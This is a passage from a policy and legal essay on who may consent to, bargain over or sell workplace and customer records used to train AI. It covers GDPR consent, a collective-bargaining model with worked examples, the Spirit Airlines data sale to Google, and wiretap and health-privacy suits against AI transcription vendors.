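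Even this narrower right could obstruct the technology that Acemoglu and colleagues want. One of their examples is an assistant for aircraft mechanics that suggests tests and repairs but still relies on the mechanic's training and judgement. They imagine it learning from "a vast set of field cases" that experienced technicians have encountered. If enough of those technicians refused, an airline might be unable to build it. The right to refuse would cover tools that make mechanics better at their jobs as well as tools that replace them, though a mechanic might refuse only the second kind if the airline told her which it was building. A right to payment would make both kinds more expensive but wouldn't let one person block either.

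### Why an employee's consent is suspect

An employer could answer much of this by asking staff to sign a form, but an employee often isn't free to refuse. In *Data Rights for Workers*, Kim and Leavitt argue that data protection laws are modeled on the individual consumer and don't fit the employee's situation. A shopper who dislikes a website's terms can usually go elsewhere. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), which describes their argument, a worker may depend on her employer for both her income and her health care. She may also have signed the form on her first day, years before anyone thought of the use her employer now has in mind.

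If dependence on an employer undermines consent to AI training, it should arguably undermine consent to the job as well. This is a serious objection, because people accept their wages and hours under the same pressure, and few of us conclude that their employment contracts are void. One answer is that the law already refuses to enforce some terms that people under pressure would accept, such as pay below the minimum wage. Another is that a job applicant can compare wages, but a clause on future uses of her records rarely comes with a stated payment, and if every large employer has the same clause, she gains nothing by looking elsewhere. This suggests that consent would mean more if employers offered a separate payment for it and kept employees who refused.

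American workers mostly lack even the data rights that consumers have. Of 19 recent state data protection laws, only California's covers workers, who can see the data their employer holds about them, ask for its deletion and opt out of its sale. Ajunwa thinks the right to opt out implies a degree of ownership. Kim and Leavitt doubt that extending the consumer laws to workers would be enough. Employers have good reasons to keep complete personnel files, so workers shouldn't always be able to have theirs deleted. The laws also don't cover de-identified data, which an employer could still use against its workforce as a whole, for example to look for signs of union organising.

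Kim and Leavitt therefore want the law to recognise workers' collective interest in data. For instance, a union representative might see the data that an employer uses to set wages, and make the employer justify how it collects that data. They leave the details open but point to German law, which requires employers to consult workers about planned changes in technology.

### Consent and its alternatives in European law

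European law does cover employees, but it makes their consent hard for employers to rely on. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be free, specific and informed, and a person can withdraw it at any time. According to the regulation's preamble, consent should not be relied on where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines that employees can seldom consent freely to their employer's use of their data. As an exception, it gives the example of a film crew shooting in an office. The employer may ask the people who sit there for consent, as long as anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffers no penalty. By the same reasoning, an employer that wanted valid consent to train AI on employees' calls would have to let them refuse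 without penalty or much inconvenience.

But the employer may not need consent, because the GDPR offers other legal bases. A company can use an employee's bank details because it has to pay her under her contract, and it can report her earnings because tax law requires it to. Neither basis easily covers training a model, since the company can employ her without doing that. It is more likely to rely on its legitimate interests, which means it must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and weigh the aim against her rights and interests. It doesn't have to ask her first, but she can object afterwards, and it must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. So a rule that protects workers from meaningless consent can lead to employers not asking them, and deciding for themselves whether their interests outweigh the workers' unless a regulator or a court steps in.

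The company also has to respect purpose limitation, which means that it must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, it considers how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, its relationship with the person, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect her, and what safeguards there are. Suppose the company told its agents that it records calls to check quality. Playing the login call to a new recruit is close to that purpose. Using the call to fine-tune a tool that suggests replies is further from it, and could eventually lead to the agent losing her job. Selling the call to a developer she has never heard of is further still. If she consented to the new purpose, the company would not need this test, but it would again have to show that she consented freely.

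Veena Dubal, a law professor, argues that European data laws mistakenly treat workers as autonomous individuals who can protect themselves with rights such as transparency and consent, even though the law subordinates workers to the firms that employ them. A review on the legal site Jotwell contrasts her approach with Ajunwa's. Dubal would tighten the restrictions on what employers can do with workers' data and increase the penalties, while Ajunwa would give workers a long-term right to the value of the data. If workers can't freely refuse, a ban protects them better than a right to sell. But a ban would also stop workers who want to sell, and they may reasonably resent losing the money for the sake of their own protection.

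### Selling a past employer's files

Individuals can be sellers too. Suppose a consultant built a spreadsheet that helped a supermarket chain set its prices. She has since left the consultancy, and an AI company offers her money for the file, which may not be hers to sell. OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, which raises the same problem.

The consultant can agree to the use of her own personal data, and she can sell an explanation of how she approached the job. The consultancy probably owns the copyright in the spreadsheet, so she can't license a copy. The consultancy can't approve the sale alone, because the file contains the supermarket's costs and margins, which the consultancy has probably promised to keep secret. The supermarket could release it from that promise but probably doesn't own the copyright. A proper sale therefore needs the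 agreement of all three. In practice the consultant may not ask either company, since neither is likely to notice an upload from her home computer.

The buyer could tell her to remove the confidential parts first, but she would then have to decide alone what counts as confidential, a question the consultancy might send to its lawyers. If she gets it wrong, she has broken her agreement with her old employer, and the buyer has the file. Even if she removes the supermarket's name and figures, she has no right to license what is left, and the file loses some of the realism that made it worth buying.

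This case is a problem for anyone who bases the individual's claim on authorship. If she may sell the spreadsheet because she built it, she needs to explain why the consultancy's money and the supermarket's data give them no claim to it. She could instead claim only that nobody should sell a shared record without the others' agreement. She could then object when the consultancy sells its archive, but she would also have to ask before selling the spreadsheet. I think most professionals would accept those terms if asked, although many archives would go unsold. Permission is simpler when fewer people are involved. A freelancer who kept her copyright still needs her client's agreement to release confidential material, but a lone app developer may be able to sell an abandoned prototype to Google without asking anyone.

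The consultant can also sell her skill without the file by building a new spreadsheet for an invented shop, using the general knowledge she was free to take with her when she left. The AI company gets less of the mess of a real business, but it can ask her why she made each choice, and it doesn't have to worry about a claim from the supermarket.

### Paid experts and the Outlier complaints

A large industry already pays people to make records for training AI. Scale AI, a US company, runs Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes in subjects such as physics and coding. The company pays them by the task, and the purpose and price are explicit.

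An explicit price can still be too low. Ajunwa notes that Kenyan workers who labelled offensive text to help train ChatGPT earned as little as $1.32 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the outsourcing companies that manage such work. A physicist's consent also covers only herself, and what she sells may hurt other physicists who would have refused to sell.

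Scale may also be collecting more from its freelancers than the answers it pays for. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against the company over alleged tracking of Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, noyb went to several regulators because Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead.

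The complaints allege that Scale let outside companies track people while they worked, put them through repeated biometric identity checks, and failed to answer requests for their own data. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. According to the same article, the French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. If that is right, Scale was paying for finished answers while Fullstory also recorded how people wrote them. A noyb lawyer, Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on.

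Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent to them, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. The complaints are about surveillance of people who make training data and don't show that anyone trained a model on the traces. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

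Scale's appeal to consent fits poorly with its own notice about a separate screen-monitoring tool. Popular AI (2026) examined the notice in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The tool captures an image roughly once a minute on some projects. Contributors switch it on themselves, but in the notice Scale relies on legitimate interests and expressly not on GDPR consent. Contributors who refuse can stay on Outlier and take unmonitored projects, but they can't start or continue paid sessions on the monitored ones. That is more choice than Meta first gave its employees. Its value to a contributor depends on how much unmonitored work there is in her field and what it pays.

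## The claim that workers should decide as a group

Workers at one company can undercut each other. If two support agents are equally good at calming angry customers, a developer may need chats from only one of them, so one agent's refusal may achieve nothing if the other agrees. Some unions and economists therefore think workers should decide together whether anyone may train on their records, and bargain together over the price.

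### Bargaining against your own records

Cullen and colleagues make the most precise argument for this claim, using a model of a company that bargains with its workers in two periods. In each period, the company agrees a wage with each worker, who then chooses how much of her knowledge to use at work, where the company can record it. The company can't write a contract that requires her to use particular knowledge, because it doesn't yet know what she knows. In the first period, neither side can commit to a wage for the second. Between the periods, the company trains an AI system on records of the first period's work.

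The system affects the next wage talks even if the company never replaces anyone. What matters is the company's fallback, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. Without AI, it gets nothing from a job it can't fill. With AI, it can run the system in the worker's place or give it to an unskilled replacement. Let $\theta$ be what the worker produces in a period (here it stands for her skill, not a model's parameters) and $\alpha$ what the AI produces in the same job. Hiring her then adds only $\theta - \alpha$ to what the company would have anyway, and nothing at all if the AI is at least as good as she is. If the company owns the records, her wage in the second period is

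$$w_2 = \gamma \cdot \max(\theta - \alpha,\ 0)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that she can bargain for. Without AI she would get $\gamma\theta$.

A worker who expects this has a reason to hide some of what she knows in the first period. Cullen and colleagues prove that such hiding can leave everyone worse off, including the company. In their extreme case, workers lose nothing by hiding what they know, and the AI never outperforms even the least skilled worker. They all hide everything, so the company gets no output in the first period and no useful AI in the second. Real workers can't go that far, since an agent who solved no calls would soon lose her job. But the result explains why a company might gain from a believable promise not to train on its staff's records.

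### An example with three workers

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a skill of 10 and Carl has a skill of 4. The AI reaches 0.8 of the best recorded worker's skill, workers get half of any gain from a deal, and all three reveal what they know. Without AI, Ana and Ben would each earn 5 in the second period and Carl would earn 2, for a total pay of 12 out of a total output of 24.

If the company owns the records, it has an AI that produces 0.8 × 10 = 8 in any of the three jobs. Hiring either Ana or Ben adds 10 − 8 = 2, so each earns 1. Hiring Carl adds nothing, so he earns 0. Total pay falls to 2. Output rises to 28, because Ana and Ben still produce 10 each and the AI raises the output of Carl's job from 4 to 8.

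Individual ownership does not fix this, although about 70 percent of the workers whom Cullen and colleagues asked favoured it. Each worker could now take her records away if the talks failed, and could charge for whatever they add to the AI in all three jobs. But if Ana refuses and Ben consents, his records still produce an AI of 8. Her records therefore add nothing, and she earns half of 10 − 8, which is 1. Ben also earns 1, because the company can use Ana's records if he refuses. Carl still earns 0, since the AI copies the best worker and his records add nothing. Total pay is again 2, and output is again 28.

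Under collective ownership, the three workers bargain as a union. If the talks fail, the company loses all of them and all their records, so it gets nothing. The two sides therefore bargain over the whole output of 28, and the workers get half.

| Who controls the records | Total pay | Output | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| The company | 2 | 28 | 26 |
| Each worker | 2 | 28 | 26 |
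| The workers together | 14 | 28 | 14 |

Joint wage bargaining alone would not achieve this. If Ana, Ben and Carl negotiated together but the company kept the records, it could use the AI in all three jobs without a deal and produce 24. A deal would add only 4, of which they would share 2. Their gain comes from being able to withdraw all the records at once. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that the paper's March 2026 version still concludes that collective bargaining over work data removes the harm that individual sellers do to each other.

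Individual ownership has one advantage over company ownership in the model. Workers no longer lose by revealing what they know, so they have no reason to hide it. Production becomes efficient again, but the workers may get little or none of the benefit.

### What the result depends on

The example assumes that the AI can learn the same things from Ana's records as from Ben's. Suppose instead that Ben's skill is only 4. The AI would then reach 3.2 without Ana's records and 8 with them. Under individual ownership, a deal with Ana adds 6.8 in her own job and 4 in each of the other two, a total of 14.8. She earns 7.4, more than the 5 she would earn without AI, while Ben and Carl earn nothing. So a right to sell one's own records can work very well for an expert whom nobody else can match, but most support agents are not in that position.

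Cullen and colleagues' general argument rests on a weaker assumption, that each worker's records improve the AI less when the company already has other workers' records. This assumption may be wrong for a company archive, because its messages often make sense only together. Each contributor could then hold out for a high price, and the demands might add up to more than the archive is worth. Group bargaining would help here too, but by stopping workers from blocking a sale rather than by stopping them from undercutting each other.

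The model also assumes that withdrawing the records makes the AI useless to the company. Deleting Ana's chats from a server doesn't remove what a trained system has already learned from them. For collective ownership to work as in the example, the workers need a right to make the company either stop using the system or retrain it without their records.

In the model, workers have no better alternative, so Carl stays even at a wage of 0. In practice, he would leave or the company would dismiss him.

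The model also leaves out the cost of building the AI. In the example, collective ownership gives the company only 2 more than it would have without AI. If the system cost 3 to build, the company wouldn't build it, even though the system would raise output by 4. For the company to build it, the union would have to accept part of the cost, which it would do only if it believed the company's figures.

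### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

Workers rarely have the power that the model gives them, and the flight attendants of Spirit Airlines didn't. Spirit, an American budget airline, entered bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. On 14 August it held an online auction for its internal data, which Google won with a bid of $10 million. Travel Radar reports that the second-highest bid was $7.5 million, from Mercor, another AI company.

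Airways reports that the schedule filed with the court lists about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams items in the archive. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) counts about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records in it. If Google had been buying only the emails and Teams items, it would have paid less than two cents for each.

The sale left out Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles, but its privacy terms protected staff much less. The agreement mentioned the privacy of consumers but not of employees, according to Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. US bankruptcy law has a similar gap. Since 2005 it has restricted sales of personal information that would break a company's privacy policy, but only for customers' information. Google had also chosen and paid the firm that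 would de-identify the data, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*.

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA (AFA), the union that represented Spirit's cabin crew, objected to the sale, although the same article remarked that a bankrupt estate "has nobody left to object". The union told the court that employee data, such as time cards, travel records and tax forms, was more confidential than customer data but got far less protection. According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, it asked the court to exclude all flight attendant data. AFA's president, Sara Nelson, went further in a statement that CWA, its parent union, published: "Our data simply is not for sale." The judge, Sean Lane, postponed his decision so that he could consider the objection, Fortune (2026) reports. The privacy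 group EPIC and Seema Patel, a law professor, later filed a brief in support of the union.

On 8 October, 121 members of Congress wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit. Their letter, which appears on a website of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), asked for six safeguards. The lawmakers wanted the companies to:

- leave out employee information as far as possible, including time cards and payroll data
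- agree a method of de-identification with the affected workers
- protect sensitive facts, such as medical requests and disciplinary records, even after removing names
- have an independent reviewer check the employee data, and limit its later use and transfer
- review labour records and staff communications before any transfer, and ban the profiling of groups of workers
- exclude everything from voluntary safety programmes

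The last request has the least to do with privacy for its own sake. Airlines rely on pilots and other staff to report mistakes and fatigue voluntarily. If these reports can reach an AI developer, employees may stop making them. They could then withhold a warning about an unsafe landing, and passengers would bear some of the risk.

Google accepted new terms in November. As Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports, the sale now excludes:

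- health and medical data
- results of alcohol and drug tests
- safety and disciplinary records
- identification documents

The union also won a say in choosing an independent assessor. The contractor that de-identifies the data must estimate the risk that somebody could still identify passengers or employees from it. The assessor examines that estimate before the contractor may certify the data, according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. Google must keep the data confidential and may not try to identify anyone in it, though people dispute how well such measures protect workers.

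AFA announced that the objections had been withdrawn on the night of 9 November. Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) credits a coalition of unions and public interest groups with "an historic win for worker privacy protections". In a formal notice on 17 November, the union made its withdrawal conditional on a court order that substantially matched the new terms. Lane approved the sale from the bench the same day. He found, in the court filing that Smalley quotes, that the procedures for de-identifying and preparing the data complied with the applicable data protection laws.

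The union won real protections, but not the exclusion of all flight attendant data that it had asked for. None of the reported terms gives former staff a share of the $10 million or a veto over what Google trains. The flight attendants couldn't withdraw their records, but they could object in court, and Spirit's creditors had to wait three months for a sale that the judge had been due to consider in August. A bankrupt company has to keep paying its lawyers during a delay, so even a claim that might have failed had some bargaining value.

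Some people affected by the sale had no part in the settlement. Spirit's archive presumably contains many messages by managers and office staff, whom a flight attendants' union doesn't represent. They seem to benefit from the new terms, but they didn't vote on them. Employees of other airlines have no protection if tools trained on the archive reduce the value of their skills. Spirit won't hold wage talks again, so any loss of bargaining power will affect people who work elsewhere, including its former staff in their next jobs.

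### Agreements at companies still in business

A union at a company still in business can stop some records from being made. In December 2024 the Alphabet Workers Union reached a contract with Accenture for about 25 people who worked on Google's help pages. Fortune (2024) reports that the contract bans Accenture from monitoring their keystrokes or mouse movements, and sets up a committee through which managers must consider workers' views on software tools. If no process trace is made, the question of who owns it doesn't arise. But the ban doesn't prevent anyone from training AI on the finished help pages, and most of the original group had been laid off the year before the contract was reached.

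Performers and writers have negotiated directly over AI. The actors' 2023 contract included a consent rule, but the writers' contract of the same year left training unsettled, and their guild only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was illegal. Video game performers won something closer to collective ownership in 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months. Their contract lets them suspend consent to new material from their digital replicas during a strike, so a game studio can lose the performers and their replicas at the same time, much as the company in the model loses both its staff and its AI.

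German employees can act as a group without joining a union, through an elected works council that represents everyone at a workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform, including keystroke logging and most systems for recording calls. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. But this power depends on whether the technology can monitor staff, not whether it uses AI. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company didn't need the council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts that the company couldn't see into. A council that wants to control whether records are later used to train AI should therefore include limits on reusing them in its agreement about the monitoring system.

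Such an agreement also has to be enforced. One German company had agreed with its works council on which employee data it could send to its American parent to test new personnel software. It also sent other data, including salaries and tax numbers. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded 200 euros to the employee who sued. That case wasn't about training AI, but a company that hoped to sell its archive for millions might well risk a few claims of that size.

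### Unequal members and former staff

Workers in a group may want different things. If Ana, Ben and Carl divide their 14 equally, each gets 4.67. Carl earns more than twice what he would without AI, but Ana and Ben earn less than the 5 they would have had. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in skill could cause serious friction within a union. In this case the group could easily solve the problem by paying everyone their old wage and dividing the remaining 2.

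Compromise is harder if Ben's skill is 4 and Ana is the only expert. The group can then win 13. Even if it divides the money in proportion to skill, Ana gets about 7.2, slightly less than the 7.4 she could get alone. Ben and Carl could also outvote her and impose equal shares of 4.33. A union that wants to keep its best members may have to let them negotiate extra pay, as film actors do, above a minimum that protects everyone else.

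A vote can also override a worker who doesn't want a company to imitate her, whatever it pays. The argument for collective control doesn't require overriding her, because Ana and Ben undercut each other only when they sell. A union could forbid members to sell their records below an agreed price and still let each of them refuse to sell. The model assumes that the company gets everyone's records once there is a deal, so it doesn't show how many workers could refuse before such an arrangement failed.

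Former staff are a bigger problem, because people who have left wrote much of a typical archive. Suppose that Ana and Ben again have skills of 10, but Ben retires and the company keeps his records. Even if Ana and Carl withdraw their own records, the company will still have an AI with a skill of 8. Their two jobs produce 18 with a deal and 16 with the AI alone, so Ana and Carl share half of the difference, which is 1. Without AI they would have shared 7. A group of current employees therefore has little bargaining power unless it also controls the records of those who left before them.

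US labour law doesn't make it easy for workers to decide as a group. In most industries, an employer's duty to bargain covers current employees but not retired ones. Current staff might also be tempted to approve a sale of their predecessors' messages and keep the money. A trust that gave votes and payments to everyone whose records were in the archive would be fairer, but someone would have to find people who left ten years ago and decide how much each person's records counted.

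### Records from somewhere else

Even a united workforce can't withdraw records it doesn't control. Suppose the company can buy an AI trained on another firm's archive that produces 6 in each job. If talks with Ana, Ben and Carl fail, the company still produces 18 rather than nothing. A deal then adds 10, of which the workers get 5. If the outside system produces 8 in each job, they get 2, the same as if the company had owned their records from the start. So the collective's gain depends on how good the next-best AI is, and a union at one company has little influence over that.

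The bidding for Spirit's archive suggests that developers do have other sources. Aero Corner's *Google Wins a $10 Million Bankruptcy Auction for Spirit Airlines’ Internal Data* (2026) points out that Mercor, the runner-up, already pays people to make the kind of specialised data that Google was trying to buy. But Mercor was still willing to pay $7.5 million for the real records, so it presumably didn't regard the two as perfect substitutes. Workers have the most bargaining power over information that only their employer's archive contains, such as how its own systems fail, and the least over general skills that people elsewhere can demonstrate.

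Bargaining across a whole industry would reduce the problem, because one negotiation would cover the records of competing firms. But developers could still buy records abroad or hire people to make new ones. Industry-wide bargaining would also give the group more power to keep useful tools off the market or make them expensive, and customers who would benefit from a better support system don't get a vote in either the union or the company.

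### Workers without a union

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), by EPIC and the workers' rights institute NIWR, says that unionisation in 2025 was at its highest since 2009 and that nearly half of US workers would join a union if they could. The first claim is plausible for the number of union members but not for their share of the workforce. Union members made up 12.3 percent of American employees in 2009 and 9.9 percent in 2024, when the private-sector share was about 6 percent.

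Industry-wide bargaining could more than double the share of US workers covered by collective agreements, according to statistical modelling published in March 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports such bargaining. But this would need major changes to labour law, which might come too late for archives like Spirit's, whose sale was approved six months after the last flight.

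Washington state's proposed ban on selling workers' data, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would protect people sooner, because they would not have to win a union election first. A support agent at a small software company would get the same protection as a flight attendant with a national union. The ban would also help workers at other companies by removing one source of the outside records that weaken their bargaining position.

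A ban on sales alone would not stop a company from training its own AI. In the example, such a company could still pay Ana, Ben and Carl a total of 2. Developers could also buy similar archives in states without a ban. An absolute ban would prevent workers from agreeing to a sale that paid them well, and in the model, that outcome makes collective ownership better than having no AI.

Legislators could deal with the last objection by allowing a sale if the workers' elected representatives approved it. A union could then trade its approval for money, limits on use or a promise about jobs. The ban would still apply to workers without representatives, who would have to elect some before they could sell anything.

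## The claims of patients, callers and clients who were recorded

A union and an employer could agree on how to use a set of recordings without asking the patients, callers or clients who were recorded. Suppose a patient sees her doctor about headaches and tells him that she has been drinking more since her divorce, which she hasn't told her sister. She tells the doctor because he needs to know it to treat her, and she expects the nurse to see it for the same reason. On this argument, the hospital needs new permission from her to train an AI model on the conversation, because it would be using her words for a purpose she didn't have in mind.

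The doctor and the hospital can't give that permission on the patient's behalf, whatever they agree with each other. If a friend lends you her key so that you can water her plants, you and your flatmate can't decide to let someone else sleep in her bed. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues more generally that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to a setting with different norms can wrong them even if it was never secret.

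But people also expect professionals to learn from them. A patient can't forbid her doctor from remembering her case when the next patient complains of headaches, so it isn't obvious why she should be able to forbid a model from learning the same lesson. One answer is that the doctor owes her secrecy, while training often means giving her words to a company she has never dealt with. This is a good answer, but it makes her complaint about who receives her words rather than the new purpose they are used for. A hospital that trained a model on its own computers, for its own doctors, could reply that nobody new had received them.

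### One visit through an ambient scribe

Before the visit starts, the doctor asks something like "Do you mind if I use software to help with my notes?" and the patient agrees. This may be the only time anyone asks her permission. A phone or computer then records the conversation and sends the audio to the scribe vendor's servers, where software transcribes it and drafts a clinical note. The doctor corrects and signs the note, which then goes into the patient's medical record.

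The patient's consent covers recording the audio and drafting the note. The signed note needs no separate permission, because the doctor would have written one anyway. It is much less clear that the patient has agreed to let the vendor keep a copy for itself, because she agreed to help with her own note, not with other patients' notes. The vendor might have the audio, the transcript, and both the draft and the signed note. The two versions of the note are valuable together because they show what an expert changed. If the draft says she drinks "occasionally" and the doctor changes this to "daily", a developer has an example of a mistake with its correction.

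A patient may not be able to get the audio of her own visit. Gail Renee Raphael claimed a right under Washington state law to an AI scribe's recording of her telehealth visit, and a court ruled against her, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The dispute was over an exception for information that a provider compiles and keeps solely for purposes such as quality assurance or administration. A clinic that relies on this exception should arguably not let its vendor train on the same recording, because the recording would then have another purpose.

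### What US health privacy law allows

The main US health privacy rules, made under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, already limit the purposes for which identifiable records may be used. Without a patient's permission, a hospital may use her records to treat her, to get paid and to run itself, which includes improving its care and training its staff. Some in-house AI work could probably count as running itself. For most other purposes, including selling the records, the hospital needs her signature on a form that describes the use, though research has its own rules.

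A scribe vendor may use identifiable patient records only as HIPAA and its contract with the hospital allow. It can use them to provide the service and to manage its own business. Building a better product to sell to other hospitals is hard to classify as either, and lawyers disagree about how much routine product improvement qualifies.

Once someone has de-identified a record, HIPAA no longer restricts it, and the hospital or the vendor can train on it or sell it without telling the patient. One way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, provided that the hospital doesn't actually know of a way to identify the patient from the rest. The other is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A vendor may de-identify records only if its contract with the hospital permits it, so the use of a patient's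 words can depend on a contract she will never see. Voice prints are among the 18 identifiers, which makes the audio much harder to release than the transcript.

This is a large gap if her complaint is about purpose. She told the doctor about her drinking so that he could treat her headaches, and removing her name doesn't change that. De-identification addresses much more of her complaint if it is about who finds out about her drinking, as long as nobody can work out who she is.

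Some recent rules put more emphasis on purpose. An Illinois law of August 2025 requires therapists to tell clients in writing what an AI tool is for, and to get their consent, before using it to record or transcribe a session. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, health organisations should assess the data protection risks before they adopt one. Under UK law, a vendor that handles recordings on a hospital's behalf may act only on the hospital's instructions. If the vendor trains models for its own purposes, it must justify that use itself.

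### The suits against Sharp HealthCare and other hospitals

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so American patients have turned to state privacy and wiretapping laws. In April 2025, Abridge announced that Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, was introducing the company's scribe across its clinics (Abridge, 2025). Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp clinic that July. According to KPBS (2025), Saucedo alleges in his lawsuit that he learned of the recording only when he read his medical notes, and that Abridge's software had itself inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented".

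Saucedo filed the suit in a California state court in November 2025 and wants to represent other patients too. The suit alleges that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation. In May 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, by the lawyers Farley and Saladrigas (2026), still described the suit as a case to follow and also listed a similar California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*.

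More suits over Abridge's scribe have followed. TechTarget reports that patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare filed a proposed class action in federal court in California in April 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* that a class action in Pittsburgh accused health-care providers in November of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, also reported in November, is more directly about training. A parent alleges that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products, and that the hospital failed to get proper consent. According to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the complaint alleges that families' private disclosures became "raw materials" for AI. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.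 The parent also says that nobody told her family about the scribe. If she is right, the judge may be able to decide the case without ruling on whether permission to record a visit includes permission to train on it.

### Whether an AI vendor is an outside listener

Callers have brought similar claims against companies that process phone calls. Section 631 of California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act forbids intercepting a call without the consent of everyone on it. A party to a call can't eavesdrop on it, so the courts have to decide who is an outsider. In a 1975 case, a man recorded his own phone conversation and later played the tape to other people, and the court found no violation. In a 1985 case, a woman had someone listen secretly to her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court let the ex-husband sue the listener, whom it called an "unannounced second auditor".

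Judges have used two tests to decide whether an AI company that transcribes another firm's calls is more like the firm's tape recorder or a secret listener. Under the extension test, the company counts as a tape recorder unless it uses the calls for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it counts as a secret listener if it is able to use the calls for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

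A judge defends the capability test in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), though the test may seem harsh because almost anyone who holds a recording could misuse it. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's to order a pizza, and an AI assistant run by the company ConverseNow took the call. The judge endorsed an earlier court's reasoning that section 631 has a separate clause against using what an eavesdropper learns, which would add little if people counted as eavesdroppers only after using the information. The secret listener in the 1985 case also broke the law regardless of what they planned to do with what they heard.

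ConverseNow would probably have lost at this stage under either test, because it advertised on its website that processing "millions of live conversations each month" improved its system. The choice of test matters more for a vendor that promises not to train on calls unless its client agrees.

Google was in that position in *Ambriz v. Google LLC*. Its software transcribes customer service calls and suggests replies to the agents, much like the tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. People who had phoned companies including Verizon and Home Depot sued Google. The court dismissed their first complaint in 2024 but let an amended version proceed in February 2025. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes with the business client's permission. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the judge adopted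 the capability test and treated those terms as evidence that Google could use the data. This fits the patient's argument well, because permission from a client such as Verizon is not permission from the caller.

Google now argues that the callers themselves consented. In June 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint, arguing that its clients had told callers that they recorded calls and let outside providers use the recordings, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The callers responded in August that Google can't rely on consent based on other companies' policies. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google replied in September. If Google wins on this point, vendors may need only a better notice at the start of the call.

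### Rulings for and against callers

Two later rulings in California favoured the people on the recordings. In November 2025, a judge applied the capability test to Invoca, which analyses calls for other businesses, and let the case continue. In August 2026, another judge let wiretap claims proceed against Otter.ai, which records and transcribes meetings. The plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter had kept conversations and used them to develop its models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The judge dismissed some other claims.

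Both judges had to assume that the allegations were true, and proving them is harder. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a federal appeals court ruled in July 2025 against a shopper who had used the shoe company's website chat. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* explains that her evidence showed at most that the chat vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them or tried to. The ruling doesn't settle whether a vendor is an outsider, but it means that a caller who relies on what a vendor could do may survive a motion to dismiss and still lose.

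Other courts have sided with the vendors for quite different reasons:

- A San Francisco court ruled in December 2025 that Dialpad was immune because it is itself a telephone company and its AI is part of the phone service, according to Keker, Van Nest & Peters' *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* (2025). That firm represented Dialpad.
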